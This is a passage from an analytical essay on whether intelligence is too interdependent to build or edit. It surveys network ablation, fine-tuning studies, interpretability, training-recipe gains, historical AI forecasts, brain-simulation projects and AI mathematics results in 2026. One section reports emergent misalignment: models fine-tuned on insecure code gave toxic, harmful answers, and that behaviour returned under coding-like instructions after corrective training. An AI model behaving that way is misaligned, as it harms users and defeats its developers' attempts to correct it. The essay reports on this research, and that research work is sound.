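Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range, so compensation can be predictable. The proportions don't apply to whole networks, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood.

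The songbirds' slow recovery suggested adjustment rather than a spare part, because an independent spare should take over at once. These networks do compensate at once, with no change in their weights, but the compensating units depend directly on the part that the researchers disabled. Instant recovery is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

### Narrow training with broad effects

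Engineers more often change a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, according to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The harmful answers did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the flaws as educational. Since almost the same code had different effects depending on its apparent purpose, the models must have learned something more general than how to write bad code.

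Researchers have repeated the result widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on wrong advice in any of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, had a similar effect, and subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, fell in all four model families it tested.

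This result is weaker support for the interdependence view than it appears, because a single shared cause could also explain why a change in one narrow skill altered behaviour so broadly. *Persona Features* traces much of the change to a few directions in the models' activity, one of which corresponds to a toxic character. If many kinds of answer depend on a variable for the speaker's character, training that moves this variable will affect them all, even if the skills themselves don't depend on one another. A system can have such broad effects and still be easy to understand, as with a thermostat that controls twenty rooms.

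However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the change affected some questions much more than others, and that the models' activity before the narrow training partly predicted which. The change can also be hard to undo. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that researchers trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model gave almost no bad answers on standard tests, but they returned on two of the eight test questions when its instructions resembled those for a coding task. The second round of training had taught the model when to behave well but had not fully removed what it learned in the first.

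Engineers who *want* broad effects often fail to get them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often changed the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) had found something similar in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained older Claude models on cases like those in a particular test of misbehaviour, the models' scores on the test improved but their results in separate audits did not. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though this training looked less like the test.

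These findings don't conflict, because the breadth of an effect seems to depend on what the examples have in common and on what the network can already represent. A network trained on a thousand deliberately flawed programs may learn that the assistant means harm, since that is a simple explanation for all of them, while one trained on a thousand polite refusals may learn only a rule about when to refuse. Nobody can yet reliably predict how broad an effect will be. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from the training data often leaves the trait in place. For two traits they studied, having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts did not.

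Still, some targeted changes work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten failures, such as deception, one at a time. The best methods substantially reduced each failure, including on a test the agents had not trained against, and largely preserved the models' general abilities. So trained content doesn't inherently resist change, but an engineer has to test each change to find out how far it spreads.

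### Does the content have to be tangled?

Researchers disagree about how separable the parts of a trained network are. Many have believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which makes it impossible to study the neurons directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this was mostly a misreading, and that most neurons have roles people can understand, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related finding from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That suggests each output depends mainly on a small share of the neurons, though different neurons may matter for the next output.

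Others have become less ambitious. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim to decompose whole networks into parts that people could understand, but has shifted towards problems that bear immediately on safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to the urgency of safety work, so it is not good evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

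Cammarata gives the example of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Anthropic has trained language models that keep hazardous knowledge in separate modules, which an operator can switch off. How interdependent a system's parts are depends partly on the process that built it, as in the simulations where penalizing wiring produced modules.

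### Improving the recipe one piece at a time

Another way to get a better network is to change the recipe and train a new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much individual changes to the recipe contribute. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters, then changed one ingredient at a time and measured how much computation the network needed to reach the same prediction error. A gain of 2 means it needed half as much.

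| Ingredient | Newer choice against older | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its activity | Before each step, not after | 1.87 |
| Rule for sizing each weight update | AdamW, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| How the network marks word order | Rotary, not sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Formula inside each unit | SwiGLU, not GeLU | 1.17 |
| How the learning rate changes over time | Any of three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

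If the ingredients were independent, their gains would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them together to recreate an early Transformer. The product of the separate gains predicted a difference of a factor of 3.55, but the measured difference was a factor of 1.33. They also compared the modern network with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. The predicted gain was a factor of 21.7, and the measured gain was a factor of 7.9.

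They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Similarly, the design that scores 100 rises to 120 with both changes, then falls to 90 if either one is removed. The two changes together added only 20 points, but each removal lowers the score by 30, which would suggest a total gain of 60. Ablation overstates the separate gains when the changes suit one another, so the gap between 60 and 20 is evidence of interdependence within the recipe.

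The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across networks of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7. The 2.7 figure is arguably the fairer comparison, because the separate gains also come from individual runs. On a logarithmic scale, where independent gains add up, 2.7 is more than three quarters of the predicted gain and 1.33 is less than a quarter.

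Gains can also depend on the amount of computation used. Gundlach and colleagues found that prediction error, above an unavoidable minimum, falls in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for Transformers, where *C* is the amount of computation. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as *C*^0.28, or nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation increases tenfold. Their measurements show the same trend, with a gain of 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower one. An engineer who tested the Transformer only with very little computation would have greatly underestimated its advantage.

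*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and judged changes in these exponents to be negligible. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computing budgets of 2023 and find a gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes. One is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which was hardly local because it replaced the whole architecture. The other is a single adjustment, a better division of computation between the size of the network and the amount of text, which contributed a factor of 3.7. The extrapolation is fragile because their largest networks had only 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% either way gives totals from 485 to about 36,000.

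Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested whether better recipes depend on better data. They took one published recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a network with every combination of recipe and text. The sum of separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so they concluded that the two effects are mostly independent. At their largest training budget, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

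Patel and Han's own figures suggest more interaction than that. Independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44, but when they changed the recipe and the data together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only 15 over six years. An additive model can fit test scores well even when there is a large interaction, as it did in the example of ability as a product of ten components. Still, a factor of 15 is a large gain, and either improvement helped without the other. Engineers have kept improving the recipe even though its ingredients depend on one another.

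### From networks to brains

Artificial neural networks show that a short learning rule can produce content that is hard to edit by hand. Signs of interdependence in an adult brain, such as movement signals in most of its regions, are therefore only weak evidence against a simple learning rule. They aren't evidence for one either, since a complicated rule could produce the same interdependence.

The comparison between artificial networks and brains fails most clearly in what happens after a change. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an edit to them lasts, whereas a brain's plasticity may undo a change. Engineers can also train a new network from scratch each time they change the design, and discard the failures. An adult whose learning rule was improved would still have decades of memories and habits formed under the old one. The mice with extra NR2B are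 a closer parallel to a redesigned network, because they had the altered gene before they had learned much.

A training recipe is also less compact than its code. In Patel and Han's experiment, most of the gain came from people choosing better text. Nobody filters a young animal's experience this way. If Byrnes is right, inborn circuits do part of that job by directing attention and supplying rewards, and those circuits may be far harder to write down than the learning rule itself.

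## What did the view predict about AI, and how have the predictions fared?

If intelligence depends on many parts that work only together, engineers should find it very hard to build without first understanding the brain. Some people therefore predicted that AI would progress slowly. Others rejected this reasoning and promised a simulated brain or superhuman machines within a few decades. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

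### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known pessimistic forecast in 2011. *The Singularity Isn't Near* disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass human abilities by so much that nobody could predict what came next. Kurzweil based the date on his law of accelerating returns, the idea that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially.

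Allen and Greaves answered that faster chips would not be enough, because the machines would also need much better software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that this software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

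Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. Each advance in brain science reveals more variation and forces scientists to revise earlier theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints their line that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. They compared this to having a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy and still not knowing how it flies. The analogy also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They thought the brake would slow AI research too, but they accepted that a brain is finite, so the brake must ease eventually.

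The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes much of Kurzweil's reply. He argued that progress can be predictable overall even when individual projects are not, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. He also used the genome argument to deny that every circuit in the brain could be unique. He wanted researchers to learn how types of neuron and larger modules work and then borrow the methods for AI, and he said he had never proposed simulating a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He said much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

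A small calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Suppose that understanding the brain looks like 100 years of work at today's pace, but each question answered raises 0.9 new ones on average. The total is then 1,000 years of work. If the pace of research never changes, the brake delays success by nine centuries. If the pace doubles every decade, the original 100 years of work take about 30 years and the full 1,000 take about 61. A brake that makes the job ten times bigger only doubles the wait. (If each answer raised one new question or more, the job would never end, but a finite brain rules that out in the long run.)

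So the complexity brake also requires that brain science isn't accelerating. Allen and Greaves argued that it isn't, because scientific breakthroughs come irregularly. Progress in mapping brains has been closer to what Kurzweil described. The largest complete wiring map grew from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 166,000 in 2026, doubling about every four and a half years. Nobody has a comparable measure of understanding, and the worm's wiring map still hasn't led to a full explanation of the worm.

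The bird analogy also has an awkward implication for Allen and Greaves, since engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird.

### Yudkowsky's supersystem

Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky (2002), an enthusiast for superhuman AI, had described the mind much as defenders of the interdependence view do. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* called intelligence "a supersystem composed of many mutually interdependent subsystems" and compared these subsystems to organs. Without a heart, a person stops functioning altogether rather than becoming slightly less efficient.

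Yudkowsky argued from evolution that the interdependence should be found in the machinery people share. Suppose an eye needed five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurred independently in 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Machinery that needs many genes at once can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has all of them. If he is right, the genetic differences between people are small variations on shared machinery. This is a further reason why studying those differences reveals little about how interdependent the machinery is.

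He thought AI had failed because researchers had "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything about intelligence. In his view, early neural networks resembled an earthworm's brain at best. He expected a successful AI to start as a crude set of subsystems that people had designed to work together, on five levels from code to deliberation. But he didn't conclude that such a system would resist improvement, because designers, unlike evolution, can change several components at once.

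The systems that later succeeded look more like what he criticised. A language model is mostly one type of layer, repeated many times and trained by one general procedure. Developers add further training stages and connect the model to tools such as search engines, so the finished product is more of an assembly than the network alone. But nobody designed separate subsystems for concepts and deliberation, so if the network contains anything like them, training produced them.

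The paper's statement about neural networks has held up better. Yudkowsky wrote that they could learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", which roughly means problems where small changes keep improving the score and the computer is fast enough to make very many of them. He treated this as a serious limitation, but far more problems have met this condition than he expected.

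### A few insights or many tools?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind within weeks. They disagreed mainly about how much a single discovery could do. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which checks their forecasts against later events, Yudkowsky thought about ten insights separated AI at the time from human-level AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson thought intelligence might be more like a technology that needs thousands of small improvements, and warned that "some systems can just be a mass of details".

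Yudkowsky pointed out that humans completely dominate chimpanzees despite being close relatives, which suggests that a modest change in the brain's design made an enormous difference. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the human advantage over chimpanzees was culture. He argued that language and free hands let people accumulate what others had learned, and that culture brings little benefit below a certain threshold. He expected future machines to get most of their ability from computing power and what he called mental content, and only a little from better architecture.

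Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky held the full interdependence view. Hanson thought intelligence had many different parts, but that people could add and improve them one at a time, like the tools on a Swiss army knife. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought a few changes to the design could improve everything at once. Their forecasts therefore test how diverse the ingredients of intelligence are more than whether those ingredients resist local change.

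| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a good route to AI? | Promising | Almost worthless | Language models learned from ordinary text and surpassed it |
| Which comes first, brain emulation or AI? | Emulation slightly more likely | AI | AI, by a wide margin |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | Computing power matters a lot | No, a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind | Yes, for every leading system |
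| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Yes | Mostly not | Mostly yes, around the Transformer |
| Will one project pull far ahead within weeks? | Very unlikely | Likely at some point | Not so far |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, from the GPT-4 period, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Some commenters dispute the scoring. One points out that developers still mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little. Another thinks Hanson's model implied that deep learning could not work, because every skill would need its own engineering.

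That second complaint matters most here. A single trained network can translate, write programs and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ability needs its own separately built tool. Hanson's emphasis on content still looks right, since language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky's best counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. But Go has simple rules and a program can play itself endlessly, and DeepMind's later system for the more complicated game StarCraft II started from human games.

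It is still hard to tell whether progress came from a few insights or many. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for most of the gain in training efficiency, which supports Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few insights. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements.

### A human brain in ten years

Overconfidence was also common among people who thought brains could be rebuilt from their parts. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project, said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* He also promised a conference audience that in ten years he would send a hologram to talk to them, according to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*.

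In 2015, Markram and a large team published Blue Brain's best-known result, a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons.

By then Markram had also founded the much larger Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes how Markram and two colleagues removed much of the project's research on cognition in 2014. Eighteen laboratories left, more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in 2015 the board replaced the project's three-person leadership. The project eventually received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the European Union.

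When the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a human brain. It had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built a model of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. It had also created EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools. One of its teams was running a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to see whether a computer model of each patient's brain could help surgeons locate the source of the seizures.

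Opinions of this record differ sharply. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praise the project's "transformative impact" and count more than 3,000 publications. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the project, told *Nature* in the article that *Scientific American* reprinted, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

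Schierwagen would say the simulation failed because nobody can rebuild an integrated system from its parts. The project is a poor test of that claim, because it changed direction early and never collected most of the data it needed. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gave a more convincing explanation (Yong, 2019). Markram had come to describe the simulation as a place to test ideas about the brain, and Lindsay called the plan circular because researchers would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build it. This resembles Byrnes's point that someone who copies a brain without understanding it won't know how to fix the copy. The project could have failed in the same way even if the brain were only modestly interdependent.

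### What machines could do by late 2026

While the brain projects struggled, AI went much further than Allen and Greaves had expected. In October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned a basic logic puzzle in which a computer must decide whether a long list of conditions can all be true at once. Most computer scientists had believed the time needed had to grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The AI found a faster method, and a proof-checking program confirmed the argument.

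The same month, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim that even approximate solutions to many problems are hard to find. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

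The recent gains came mainly from training very large networks on text and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody reverse-engineered a brain to achieve them, though artificial neurons began as a crude imitation of real ones, and research on vision in cats influenced early image-recognition networks.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis also bears on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models found the core of a refutation on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. Two rival companies reached the same breakthrough at nearly the same time, which fits Hanson's picture of a whole industry advancing together much better than it fits Yudkowsky's view.

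### Which forecasts does this refute?

Allen and Greaves predicted only that the singularity would not arrive by 2045, so their prediction can't be judged yet. Many forecasters remain cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's answer was 2050. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

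The reason they gave for the date has fared much worse. They wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Engineers still lack that understanding, but they have since created software that does original research. The complexity brake may well slow anyone trying to write down a theory of the mind, but training a network doesn't require one, because the training procedure adjusts the network until it works.

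*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* made a bolder prediction, attributed to unnamed neuroscientists, that emulating networks of neurons and then vastly expanding the model was a "dead end trap" that would waste billions of dollars. Developers spent far more than that on a similar approach with far simpler neurons, and it was not a dead end.

Kurzweil was right that AI could advance without a theory of the brain. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected researchers to have effective models of the whole brain within about twenty years, and they don't.

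The AI record refutes the claim that intelligence in general is too entangled for people to build, at least for the kinds of intelligence that mathematicians and programmers use. It provides almost no evidence about whether the parts of a brain depend on one another, just as an aeroplane doesn't show that a bird's wing is simple. Nor does it show that anyone can copy or explain a brain.

Some defenders of the view reply that artificial networks are useful tools but not real intelligence, which will require biological details that nobody has discovered yet. This claim is hard to assess unless they name something the networks will be unable to do. Another reply is that developers have confirmed the view by growing their networks instead of designing them part by part. That is a fair point about the trained networks, but not about the methods that produce them, which engineers have kept improving.

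A stronger reply is that AI has advanced most where a computer can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who don't defend the interdependence view, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested one open-ended task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Judgement of this kind may draw on many abilities at once, as the view would suggest. Or the obstacle may be a lack of feedback, as it was for Simon's burglar when the dials didn't click, because training has no reliable score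 to improve.

Defenders can also point to how much data language models need. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. Human brains can evidently learn language from far less data, and the success of AI hasn't explained how. The difference could come from many interdependent inborn mechanisms or from a better learning rule.

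### Two professions and two meanings of "understanding"

Nobody seems to have surveyed both neuroscientists and AI researchers about the interdependence view, but some surveys cover related questions. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?*. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths, but respondents did not agree on which physical details matter. The median estimate was a roughly 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to emulate it, and the median predicted date for the first human emulation was around 2125. Neuroscientists as a group therefore seem to doubt that anyone will copy a brain soon, but not to consider it impossible.

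AI researchers have often doubted that scaling up existing techniques is enough. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language-processing researchers whether it would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Both surveys predate the results of 2026, and researchers who doubt that scale is enough might think that one more good idea is missing, rather than that intelligence is an interdependent system.

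The professions also want different things from an explanation. Pipa and colleagues say that understanding the brain includes knowing how it heals after an injury, and that this knowledge should lead to treatments for disease. Before operating on someone with epilepsy, a surgeon needs to know where in that person's brain the seizures start. If two circuits produce the same rhythm but respond differently to a drug, the difference matters to a doctor. For these purposes, researchers often need to know the details that vary between people and the side effects of changing one part.

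An AI developer usually wants a method that works in a machine, and can ignore details the machine doesn't need. When Kurzweil talked about learning from the brain, he meant finding methods that engineers could reuse. By that standard, a one-line learning rule would be a great success even if it left most of neuroscience unexplained. A neuroscientist who calls the brain hopelessly interdependent and a developer who calls the cortex simple may therefore disagree less than they think. AI researchers who try to explain their own trained networks face a problem closer to the neuroscientist's.
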